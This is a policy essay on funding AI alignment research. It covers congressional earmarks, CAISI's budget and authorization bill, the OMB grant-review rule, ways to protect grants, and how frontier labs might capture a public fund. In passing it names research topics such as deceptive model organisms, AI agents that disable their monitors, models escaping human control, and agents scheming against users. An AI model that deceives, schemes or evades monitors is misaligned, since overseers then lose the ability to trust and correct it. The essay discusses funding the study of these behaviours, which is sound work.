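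Legislators can also name topics in the reports that committees publish with spending bills, without writing them into law. Agencies usually follow these reports because the same committees will decide their next budget. In its fiscal 2027 report, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) encourages the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support research on detecting fake honey. It also directs NIST to write guidance on the security of open-source AI models within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

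Lobbying influences such requests. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, found that more lobbying for research on a rare disease was associated with more mentions of it in congressional reports ("soft earmarks"), which were in turn associated with more NIH funding. Lobbying can be useful, because a patient group may know about a neglected disease or a promising treatment that Congress has overlooked. But it favors causes with organized supporters. The people most likely to suffer from a future alignment failure don't know who they are, so they are unlikely to form a lobby.

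### Naming recipients

Congress gave up earmarks in 2011 and brought them back a decade later, with rules that require members to disclose their requests and that exclude for-profit companies. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that earmarks made up $663.2 million of NIST's $1,847.1 million budget in fiscal 2026. They accounted for nearly all of that year's budget increase, while funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

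The House committee's 2027 bill complicates the argument that Congress protects research funding. It would give NIST $446 million more than the president requested, but earmarks and a program for small manufacturers account for all of the difference. The laboratory programs would get $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. CAISI, the government's center for testing AI models, depends on that part of the budget.

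The recipients in 2026 included the University of Kansas Cancer Center, a health sciences building at the University of Maine and a "Bio-Design Innovation Hub" at an art college in Maryland, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. Maine's Susan Collins chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Maryland's Chris Van Hollen is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that wrote the bill. His office announced $58.7 million for 39 projects in the state, not all of them research, in *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks Announce Over $50 Million for Maryland Public Safety*.

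Studies of earlier earmarks suggest that such examples are typical. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), by John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman, estimated that a dollar of lobbying brought a university $11 to $17 in earmarks if a senator from its state sat on the Senate appropriations committee, and $20 to $36 if a local representative sat on the House committee. Universities with neither got no clear return.

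The economist Abigail Payne found in *Do US Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?* (2002) that earmarks may lead a university to publish more papers but that each paper tends to receive fewer citations, and that peer-reviewed funding performs better. Earmarks often pay for buildings and equipment, so some of their benefits may arrive too late for a study like this to detect. Earmarks also go to universities that want to become better at research, which is a legitimate aim even if it lowers the average at first.

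Payne and Aloysius Siow found that research money can be productive even when politics affects where it goes. They used the number of a university's alumni on the appropriations committees to isolate changes in funding that had little to do with the quality of its research. An extra $1 million led to about ten more papers, but not more citations per paper.

Letting legislators choose projects could do harm even if peer review is only modestly better than a lottery, because earmarks aren't random. They go to institutions with an ally on the right committee, and those institutions may never have had to write a proposal that anyone could reject. A single earmark could also distort a field as small as alignment, since $5 million would pay for about eight grants of the Alignment Project's average size.

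Audits are only a partial check on earmarked projects. The Government Accountability Office will continue to review a random sample of them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. These reviews may catch misspent money, but a university can account for all its spending and still do research that nobody needed.

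A ban on earmarks does not remove local influence. NIH grants go through peer review, yet Hegde's *Political Influence behind the Veil of Peer Review* (2009) found that states with a member on the House subcommittee that funds NIH received 6 to 10 percent more than they otherwise would have. The members couldn't pick the winners, but they seem to have supported research fields and types of grant that suited scientists in their states. Hegde estimated that this influence affected $1.7 billion of the $37 billion that NIH awarded in 2002 and 2003. That is under 5 percent, a much smaller problem than a budget in which named projects take more than a third.

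### Forbidding research

In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield persuaded Congress to stop the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". He wanted civilian agencies, especially NSF, to support basic science. Congress softened the rule within a year, and the department found that only a few percent of its projects didn't comply with it.

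The indirect effects were larger. Officials became wary of research whose military value would be hard to explain, and computer scientists often cite the amendment as one reason DARPA moved away from open-ended AI work in the 1970s. NSF took over some of the research the military dropped, including a group of university materials science laboratories in 1972, but Congress never gave it enough money to replace the Defense Department as a funder of basic research. Legislators who want to move research from one agency to another also have to transfer the funding.

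In 2013, Senator Tom Coburn won a narrower ban, which let NSF fund political science only if its director certified that a project promoted national security or American economic interests. The field received about $10 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of NSF's budget. NSF could have certified projects one at a time, but it canceled its next round of political science grants. Congress dropped the rule in early 2014.

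Agencies may avoid far more research than a ban prohibits, particularly if the research offends a powerful interest group. A 1996 law barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention only from using injury research money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took away the $2.6 million the agency had been spending on gun research, and officials understood that they should avoid the subject. The agency funded almost no research on gun violence until Congress provided money for it more than twenty years later.

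A ban that looks sensible could do similar damage in alignment. For example, Congress might forbid using public funds to make AI models deceptive. That would rule out publicly funded research on "model organisms", a topic that Delaney and colleagues found companies neglect. A rule against releasing such models would address the danger and still allow the research.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

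Congress is now setting a funding total and naming topics for CAISI. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would write the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The commerce secretary can currently reorganize CAISI without asking Congress.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went before the committee, would have the center measure risks to national and economic security, test models under voluntary agreements and help develop standards. The center would have no power to regulate and could not publish what a company told it without the company's consent. No government in the United States could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The text never mentions alignment, though much of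 the testing would be relevant to it.

The committee added several duties by voice vote. One amendment, from Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, covers research on explaining and interpreting AI models. Another, from George Whitesides of California, has CAISI track how far AI systems are carrying out AI research on their own.

Whitesides's topic is probably the better use of public money. Labs know how much of their research AI does, but they compete with one another and have reasons to exaggerate or conceal it, so it would be useful for a public body to measure it. Companies already do a lot of interpretability research, so public money would add more in the long-term work they have recently cut back, but a law that only names "interpretability" doesn't make that distinction. Naming a method is also risky because opinion about it can change faster than Congress can amend a law.

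The committee found it easier to add duties than to fund them. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want to endanger the bill. In July the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, was on record as supporting the $100 million, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

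The think tank IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It listed the center's tasks under the president's AI Action Plan, estimated the staff for each from interviews and from similar bodies such as AISI, and added computing, contracts and overhead. Doing all the tasks would cost up to $84 million a year. For $26 million, CAISI could run basic tests and write basic standards. IFP wants a larger CAISI, and its estimate depends on a judgment about how thoroughly the center should do each task. But even the lower figure is more than Congress has offered.

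| Amount for CAISI | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to 10 |
| House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | Up to 15 |
| Authorization in H.R. 9363 | 20 |
| IFP's estimate for a limited center | 26 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 or 28 |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center | 84 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 |

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists the president's request for CAISI as $27 million, while NIST's slides list it as $28 million. Either amount is more than the House committee would provide or H.R. 9363 would authorize, even though the president wanted to halve NIST's budget and Congress has generally supported science more than he has.

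The fiscal 2026 agreement gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research but directed only "up to" $10 million to CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reports, so NIST could legally have spent less on the center. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which raised its budget to about $15 million. If the loan isn't renewed, the House committee's figure for 2027 would not increase the center's budget. Part of that money would also have to pay for a new grant program on AI chip security and ways to verify the chips' location.

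Even a fully equipped CAISI would provide little funding for alignment research. IFP sets aside 10 percent of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, which comes to about $7 million of the $84 million. Most of the money would pay for government staff to test models and write standards.

Hiring those staff may be difficult even with enough money. The bill would let the commerce secretary bypass the usual civil service rules for no more than 15 technical experts, and pay them up to the vice president's salary. IFP estimates that a technical employee's full cost is about $350,000 a year, so 15 would cost only about $5 million. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too.

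The bill does give Congress some ways to judge the results. The commerce secretary would have to report every year on the center's budget, goals and measures of success. The law would also expire after five years, so legislators would have to decide whether to renew it, which most research programs don't require. But if the dangerous period is as short as in Gan's model, a decision after five years would come far too late to correct a mistake.

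By late July the full House had not yet voted on the bill. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte is also working on a broader AI bill that would include CAISI.

The spending bill matters more in the short term, because CAISI can operate without H.R. 9363 but not without money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12. The bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, but the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, has no figure for CAISI. Until the two chambers agree, CAISI has to plan its year around a stopgap, which normally continues the previous year's rate of spending. It cannot safely offer jobs based on the $20 million that one committee wants to authorize, let alone the $100 million that its members say they would support.

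## Direction by the president's appointees

Presidents have always had some say in federal research through the people they appoint, such as NSF's director, and through public plans that set priorities. Since August 2025 the Trump administration has tried to extend this power to individual grants, which earlier administrations mostly left to career staff and reviewers.

### Appointees who approve each grant

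On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking". It required each agency to designate a senior appointee to review its calls for proposals and its discretionary grants, meaning those whose recipients the agency chooses. The term "senior appointee" covers political managers in the senior civil service as well as people the president appoints directly (Seger, 2025, *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*). Agencies could keep using peer review, but the appointees were to treat it as advice and not routinely defer to it.

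On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the president's budget office) and more than 40 agencies proposed a regulation that would make this kind of review permanent. A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but repealing a regulation normally takes months of public notice and comment.

Under the proposed rule, senior appointees would review every discretionary grant before the agency awarded it. Each grant would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). *White House Plan to Take Over Federal Grantmaking Draws Criticism* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that agencies would also have more power to end grants that no longer served their priorities or "the national interest".

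Some of the smaller provisions would seriously hinder alignment research. Grants could no longer pay for attending conferences, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work. The rule would also extend NASA's restrictions on working with China to every agency and tighten other limits on foreign collaboration. Such limits could discourage exchanges like the Singapore Consensus, which people from 11 countries worked on.

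NSF alone makes about 11,000 new awards in a typical year. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take one appointee almost three years of full-time work. The rule would let appointees delegate the reviews, so assistants would probably make many of the decisions from short summaries.

Voters can judge a president who announces that AI research should concentrate on cybersecurity, but not thousands of separate refusals that they never hear about. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) warns that nobody would review an appointee's decision. An official could therefore reject a proposal because of a grudge against the university and say that it didn't advance the president's priorities. Voters also elect Congress, which appropriates research money for its own purposes. The rule is meant to make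 research accountable to the public, but it could make research accountable to one administration by letting appointees put the current president's priorities ahead of those purposes.

### The dismissal of the National Science Board

In late April 2026 President Trump dismissed the whole National Science Board. The White House cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about patents. The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm the government's principal officers, but Congress can let the president or a department head appoint "inferior" officers without its approval. The commerce secretary had appointed the judges in *Arthrex* as inferior officers, yet they could cancel a patent and no Senate-confirmed official could overturn their decision. The Court held that inferior officers could not have so much unsupervised power.

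The argument applies to the board because of a 2011 law meant to reduce the number of appointments the Senate had to confirm. Since then the president has appointed the board's members alone, although the board still has the legal power to set NSF's policies. If no confirmed official can overrule those policies, the members are arguably acting as principal officers without the confirmation the Constitution requires.

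Mills takes this argument seriously, though he suspects that the administration may have found it after deciding on the dismissals. He cites the board's power under the 1950 Act to approve the director's final actions, though Congress relaxed the approval requirement in 1968. The board had also responded to *Arthrex* by describing its positions as recommendations. But by law the board still establishes policy, and a court might give the law more weight than the board's description of itself.

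Even if the legal argument is right, it doesn't show that the president had to dismiss anyone. In *Arthrex* the Supreme Court left the patent judges in their jobs and gave the confirmed head of the patent office the power to review their decisions. Replacing the National Science Board's members would not solve the problem either, because new members would also lack Senate confirmation until Congress changed the law. When Mills wrote in mid-2026, NSF had gone more than a year without a confirmed director.

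### Arguments for and against political review

OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) says that the rule would prevent waste, keep funded work consistent with law and policy, hold recipients accountable, reduce the burden on them, and end unlawful discrimination. The democratic argument, which is close to Truman's, is that voters elect a president with known priorities, and that scientists who depend on grants should not have the last word on who receives them.

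Some evidence supports the administration's position. Reviewers are poor at ranking good proposals against each other, and ARPA-E's program directors often overruled them with no obvious short-term loss, so an official can reasonably reject a panel's advice. But those directors were technical experts running their own programs. A senior appointee may know nothing about the subject, and would be judging whether a proposal suits the president's priorities instead of whether it will work. Reviewing proposals before an award is also an unreliable way to find waste, because auditors can usually see it only after the money is spent.

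Political vetoes could do a lot of damage without lowering the average quality of funded research much. Suppose a fund supports 7.5 percent of its applicants, and appointees veto a tenth of all proposals for reasons unrelated to quality. Under the selection formula used for peer review, the average quality of the winners would fall by less than 3 percent, because the fund could replace each vetoed proposal with one that scored almost as well. But if the vetoed tenth included all the work on one topic, that topic would get no funding.

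Scientific bodies objected to both measures. The American Educational Research Association, in *Executive Order Targets Federal Grantmaking, Expands Political Oversight and Termination Authority* (2025), called the 2025 order "an unprecedented attack on scientific peer review." Physicists most fear the limits on foreign partners. In *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, Song (2026) interviewed a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson and thinks the rule would have stifled that work. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education told McKenzie that a later Democratic administration could use the same powers, which would create a "whiplash effect" for researchers.

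Truman might have discounted some of these complaints, since the groups represent people who depend on grants. But opposition also came from people with less at stake in peer review. Law enforcement officials and local governments criticized the rule, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. *Moody's warns proposed political review of grants a credit negative* (Devitt, 2026) reports that the credit rating agency warned the rule would weaken the finances of universities and hospitals.

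### Congress blocks the rule until December 11

OMB wanted the rule in force by October 1, 2026. It had received almost 500,000 comments when the comment period closed on July 13. Earlier that month, 47 senators had written to OMB's director to oppose the plan (Gillies, 2026, *Senators Demand Trump Administration Stop Plans*).

Congress then used its power over spending to bar the government from issuing this rule, or a "substantially similar" one, through December 11. The ban is Section 157 of the stopgap spending law, which the Senate passed 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and which President Trump signed on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The president may have accepted the ban because the law also kept the government open.

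Later in September the White House considered an order that would have let a committee of political appointees veto NIH grants. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected publicly to giving OMB a role in such decisions. The White House then dropped the order (Roll Call, *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview*, 2026), though Lim, Everett and Talcott say in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (2026) that it could return in another form.

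As of December 7, OMB had neither finalized the rule nor published a revised version. Opponents have threatened to sue, but courts normally review only final rules. If the government issues one, the first legal question may be whether OMB has the power to bind grant recipients at all. According to Potomac Law's *Major Overhaul Affecting Federal Grant Recipients*, OMB's claim to this power is easier to contest than the proposal suggests.

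The ban will lapse on December 11 unless Congress renews it. Collins and some House Democrats support an extension, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. But *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warned that none of the proposed funding bills included one in early December. Without an extension, OMB could publish a final rule as soon as it finished reviewing the comments, and the rule would generally take effect at least 30 days later.

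Individual agencies can also adopt parts of the plan without waiting for OMB. NSF removed from its draft grant guidance the provisions that rested only on the proposed rule. But the biologists' society AIBS reported in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that other agencies were still writing parts of the rule into their own policies in November. The 2025 executive order also remains in force, so blocking the rule doesn't end political review.

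### Mills's case for Congress

Mills agrees with the administration that federal research should be democratically accountable, and he thinks too little accountability may have made the system insular and risk-averse. But he calls partisan control by the White House "medicine that is worse than the disease", because research policy could swing between political fashions every four to eight years.

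Mills wants Congress to provide the accountability instead. He says it should restore Senate confirmation for the board's members, which would answer the *Arthrex* argument and give legislators a say in who governs NSF. He then wants Congress to reconsider NSF's structure as a whole, including whether the board should only advise and whether it should include the wider range of interests that Kilgore wanted. Mills does not say which structure he prefers. He argues that Congress represents more of the country's views than a president does, and that it has usually influenced science indirectly, by setting priorities, confirming appointees and deciding how much to spend.

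Congress can be unpredictable too. It has cut disease research programs to nothing from one year to the next and used spending bills to fund favored institutions. Its main advantage over a president is that many people, often from both parties, must act in public to change a law. The votes for Section 157 show that a bipartisan majority can exist even when one party controls Congress and the White House. But Congress took more than three months to stop a single rule, and stopped it for only 100 days.

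Mills also expects too much from Senate confirmation. He writes that it would prevent a president from exercising arbitrary authority over the board. Confirmation gives the Senate a say in who joins, but it doesn't stop the president from dismissing members. In March 2025 President Trump removed two members of the Federal Trade Commission whom the Senate had confirmed.

### A five-year alignment grant

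American policy on AI safety has changed several times in less than two years. Wired reported that in March 2025 the government sent the US AI Safety Institute's research partners a new agreement, dropping "AI safety" from the skills it wanted and asking them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the institute became CAISI, with more emphasis on national security. On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and twenty days later he announced an AI task force.

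Suppose a five-year grant to study how a highly capable model might escape human control began in October 2024. Within two years, the researcher would have seen a new president, a renamed institute and an order that let political appointees review grants. An appointee who took the "hoax" remark as policy might have canceled the project in September 2026, while one who waited for the task force might have wanted more work like it. Every five-year grant includes at least one inauguration day, and this one would also run through another change of president in January 2029.

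The risk of cancellation is costly even for projects that survive. Suppose a project costs $300,000 a year and produces nothing useful until the end of its fifth year. After each of the first four years, an appointee might cancel it for reasons unrelated to its progress.

| Chance of cancellation at each review | Chance that the project finishes | Average spending per finished project |
|---|---|---|
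| 0% | 100% | $1.50 million |
| 5% | 81% | $1.67 million |
| 10% | 66% | $1.87 million |
| 20% | 41% | $2.46 million |

Real projects usually produce something before they finish, so the table overstates the waste. But it shows why researchers who fear cancellation would choose projects that produce results within a year. That would push a public fund away from slow theoretical work.

Researchers might also describe their work differently to suit the president. Someone who studies whether AI agents disable their monitors can honestly call it cybersecurity, and the president's 2027 budget requested more money for CAISI than the House committee would provide. So changing the emphasis can help some alignment work. The theory of debate is harder to present as a security project, and a researcher who tried might face a call for proposals, a panel and milestones that didn't fit the work.

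### Which legal protections would hold

Fixed terms offer little protection by themselves. The members of the National Science Board had six-year terms and still lost their positions. In 1897, in *Parsons v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a fixed term limited how long an officer could serve but did not stop the president from removing him sooner. Congress can also require a good reason for dismissal, such as neglect of duty. But in 2025 the Court repeatedly let President Trump's removals of officials with this protection stand while their lawsuits continued.

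A Senate-confirmed board would be somewhat stronger because a president who dismissed its members would need the Senate's consent to replace them with allies. But the president could leave the seats empty, so a law creating an alignment fund should say that the board's existing policies and grants stay in force if it has too few members to vote.

Multi-year money also protects research from cuts the president makes late in the fiscal year. If Congress provides research money for a single year, any part that an agency has not committed by September 30 lapses. Under a 1974 law, the president can ask Congress to cancel spending and withhold the money for 45 days while it decides. A request in late August can therefore outlast the fiscal year, and the money lapses even if Congress does nothing. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid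 after such a request. A year later Collins broke with the president over more last-minute cuts (Bangor Daily News, *Susan Collins breaks with Trump on ‘illegal’ last-minute spending cuts*, 2026). Money available for five years would not lapse in this way.

The fund could also commit the full cost of each grant at the start, so that projects would not depend on later budgets, but a new fund would then grow more slowly. With $30 million a year and grants of $300,000 a year, a fund that paid annually could start 100 projects in its first year. If it set aside all five years' money for each project, it could start only 20 a year and would need five years to reach 100. If the dangerous period is as short as in Gan's model, that delay may do more harm than the protection does good. Setting aside two years' money would be a reasonable compromise, since the fund could then start 50 projects at once.

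None of this helps much if an agency can cancel a grant and take back the unspent money. In August 2025 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let NIH cancel about $783 million in grants while a lawsuit continued. It indicated that grantees probably had to take such claims to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project. A university might win its money back years after the research team had broken up.

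Clear instructions in a law have a better record. Since 2018, Congress has used spending laws to bar NIH from changing how it pays universities' overhead costs. When NIH tried to cap those payments at 15 percent in 2025, a federal court blocked the cap, partly because it violated that ban. Section 157 has also held so far, but it expires with the stopgap.

The most useful protection for an alignment grant would therefore be a permanent law listing the reasons an agency may end it. These could include misconduct, missed technical milestones and evidence that the method cannot work, but not a change in the president's priorities. The agency would have to give its reasons in writing, and the researcher could appeal before the money stopped. A new president could still choose different topics for the next round of grants, and program managers could still stop failing projects.

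## How frontier labs can capture a public fund, and what prevents it

Frontier labs can influence a public fund that studies their products through money, people, access to models and computing, the research agenda, and the information they release. A law that protects grants from a change of president doesn't protect them from this influence. Influence becomes capture when the fund serves the labs instead of the public. Nobody has shown that a public alignment fund has been captured, but companies have distorted research in other fields, and the rules of today's alignment funds allow several of the same kinds of influence.

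### What company money did to other research

The best evidence comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would.

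Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap, because the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks. A company can get a flattering result from a carefully run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to expect will work, which would be harmless. Either way, a panel that checked only whether each study was well run would miss the gap.

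In 1954 tobacco companies set up a research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which spent roughly $300 million over four decades. Much of the money went to reputable scientists, and a 1991 survey by Michael Cummings and colleagues found that most of the council's grantees believed smoking caused serious disease. The companies could still cite the grants as proof that they were investigating an open question. Company lawyers, rather than the council's scientific advisers, also chose some "special projects".

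Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1996) compared two funding routes within a second industry body, the Center for Indoor Air Research. Between 1989 and 1993 it awarded $11.2 million through peer review and $4.0 million through a route that industry executives controlled. Projects funded through the executives' route were more likely to support the industry's position on secondhand smoke. In 1998 they examined 106 review articles on the subject. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the rest.

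The comparison between tobacco companies and frontier labs has limits. A lab benefits from alignment methods that work, whereas a tobacco company had nothing to gain from proof that smoking kills. A lab's interests conflict with the public's over a narrower set of findings, such as evidence that would delay a release or strengthen the case for regulation. These are also among the findings a public fund has most reason to pay for.

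### Money and the right to score

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about 21 percent, and almost half of what partners added after the launch. Administrators who hope for another such gift have a reason not to offend the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything.

The 2025 rules also allowed direct influence, because each funder could score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI apparently didn't use this power. It says its gift had no influence on selection and only paid for additional projects that had already passed review. The dates fit this account, since full applications were due in October 2025 and AISI planned to decide by mid-November, three months before the government announced the gift.

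Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, however, were partners from the beginning. In its description of the finished competition, UK AISI says that "expert reviewers and a moderation board" assessed the full proposals, and it does not mention scores from funders. Under the rules, companies could therefore have influenced which projects were chosen, but there is no evidence that they did. AISI could settle the question by publishing which funders scored applications and whether any of those scores changed a decision.

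The harm such scores could do depends on whose money they affect. Suppose 80 proposals deserve funding, a fund can afford 60, and one company supplies a fifth of the money. Eight of the 80 would embarrass the company, and reviewers rank them no differently from the rest. If the company's money is pooled with everyone else's and the company has no vote, the fund will support about six of the eight. If the company chooses the 12 projects that its own money pays for, the number falls to about five, because the reviewers' ranking still decides how the rest of the money is spent. If a low score from the company can block any proposal, the number falls to zero.

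Letting companies give to a pooled fund without a vote on projects is therefore a good basic rule, and the US government has used it. In 2019 NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million to research on fairness in AI. NSF ran the peer review, and Amazon had no role in selecting proposals. But Amazon had a stake in the subject. Two months earlier, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that Amazon's face-analysis software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31 percent of the time and made no such errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed the test. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler (2019), in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, warned that Amazon still had the means to promote projects that suited its goals. His worry was reasonable, because a company with no vote on projects can still choose which subject it will help fund.

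A bill now in Congress, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 8516 in April 2026. It would have NSF run prize competitions on subjects that include AI safety and interpretability, with at least $1 million for each winner. NSF's director could accept money from companies but "may not consider" that support in choosing winners.

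That clause would stop a company from buying a prize, but the company could still give money only for a competition that suits it, or lobby over the measure of success, which NSF would have to publish for each competition. The bill also allows judges from the private sector. Existing law bars judges who work for a competitor in the contest, but a lab that didn't enter could still supply one. Two more sentences in the bill would close most of this gap, one barring donors from choosing the problem or the measure of success, and the other barring their employees from judging.

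The AI Safety Fund shows how easily a fund can lose its outside manager when no law requires one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, and it has had more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed it at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which the same four companies founded, began managing the money itself.

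The grants show no sign of capture. The fund received more than 100 proposals and chose 11, including one by Apollo Research on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users. But the companies' own association now decides which "urgent bottlenecks" the remaining money will address. That is acceptable for a private fund, but a public fund that relied on an outside manager would need a rule about who takes over if the manager closes.

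The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a more encouraging example. It has studied air pollution since 1980, usually with half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. Neither sponsor picks the projects. One committee of scientists oversees the research, and another, which has no part in that work, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not the sponsors like them. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry had attacked both studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed their findings.

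An alignment fund could copy the institute's two committees and its balance of sponsors. It should also ask companies for several years' money at once, so that no single result puts the next payment at risk. Limiting any one company to perhaps 10 percent of the fund would help too. Under that limit, OpenAI could have given the Alignment Project about £2.4 million alongside the other £21.4 million. Unless the government made up the difference, the fund would have supported about seven fewer projects, a loss worth accepting.

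### People who move between labs and government

Two of the Alignment Project's seven advisers, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter, have current ties to frontier labs. Kolter is a leading researcher on AI security and an obvious choice for adviser, but he helps guide the fund's research while sitting on the board of its largest known company donor.

The prospect of a future job at a lab may influence officials and reviewers more than a current one does. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A young official or reviewer may hope to work for a lab in two years, and that hope can affect a decision even if the lab offers nothing.

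Studies of other agencies differ on how much the prospect of an industry job sways officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient toward other firms they might have wanted to join. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found nearly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined law firms that defended companies had, on the whole, been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness displayed their skill. A grant reviewer's position is probably closer to the examiner's, because a lawyer can build a reputation on a hard-fought case, while few people will ever learn that a reviewer defended a proposal a lab disliked.

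People who move from labs to public funders also bring ideas with them, which is usually a benefit. Before joining AISI, Geoffrey Irving worked at DeepMind and at OpenAI, where he helped invent debate, the method that the Alignment Project's research questions cover in unusual detail. This shows that a former lab employee can shape a fund's priorities without doing anything improper. It doesn't look like capture, since the labs have done little to claim the theory of debate for themselves.

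Recusal works well when a panel member's conflict of interest concerns one applicant, such as a former student, because the member can leave the room while the panel discusses that application. It works badly for current lab employees, because so many alignment proposals could affect their employer's products or a rival's that an employee who recused properly would rarely vote. A fund can avoid this problem by sending lab employees written questions instead of giving them a vote.

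Excluding lab employees from review means more work for the remaining reviewers. If 800 proposals each needed three reviews, and a third of the 150 qualified reviewers worked at labs, excluding them would raise the load on the others from 16 reviews each to 24.

Shares are a bigger problem than job titles, because someone who left a lab three years ago may still own stock worth many times a government salary. AI companies were preparing to list their shares when Stan wrote about safety philanthropy in September 2026. A fund should ask about shares as well as employers, and treat a large holding like a current job. It could also bar the few officials who make final decisions from joining a lab for a year after they leave. Extending that rule to all technical staff would probably deter too many recruits to justify the gain in independence.

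Disclosure can't replace recusal, although it is easier. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar and earned more if the guesses were too high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. Disclosure is more useful to outsiders, such as auditors and journalists, who can look for patterns over many decisions if they can see which interests each reviewer declared and who withdrew.

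### Access to models and computing

Even a generous grant now buys little use of the best models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A grant of £1 million, the normal maximum in the Alignment Project, would cover one researcher's use at that rate for a little over two years, and an average grant would cover one year, with nothing left for salaries. Many academic projects need far less. But a team that wants to use AI agents as heavily as a lab does will depend on credits, which let it use a company's service for free up to a set amount.

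Governments are coming to depend on them too. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new British research body with up to £300 million in government money and company commitments, of which only £100 million is public. According to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the two companies will supply the rest as credits, model access and technical support. In the same month, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power to AI safety research in Britain. The UK government says the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services at its launch.

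Credits have drawbacks that cash doesn't. They usually work only on the donor's service, so they draw researchers toward that company's models. They also cost the company less than their list price, which makes a gift look larger than it is. For safety research, the worst drawback is that the company may be able to see what a researcher is testing. It could then fix the specific failure before publication without fixing the underlying problem.

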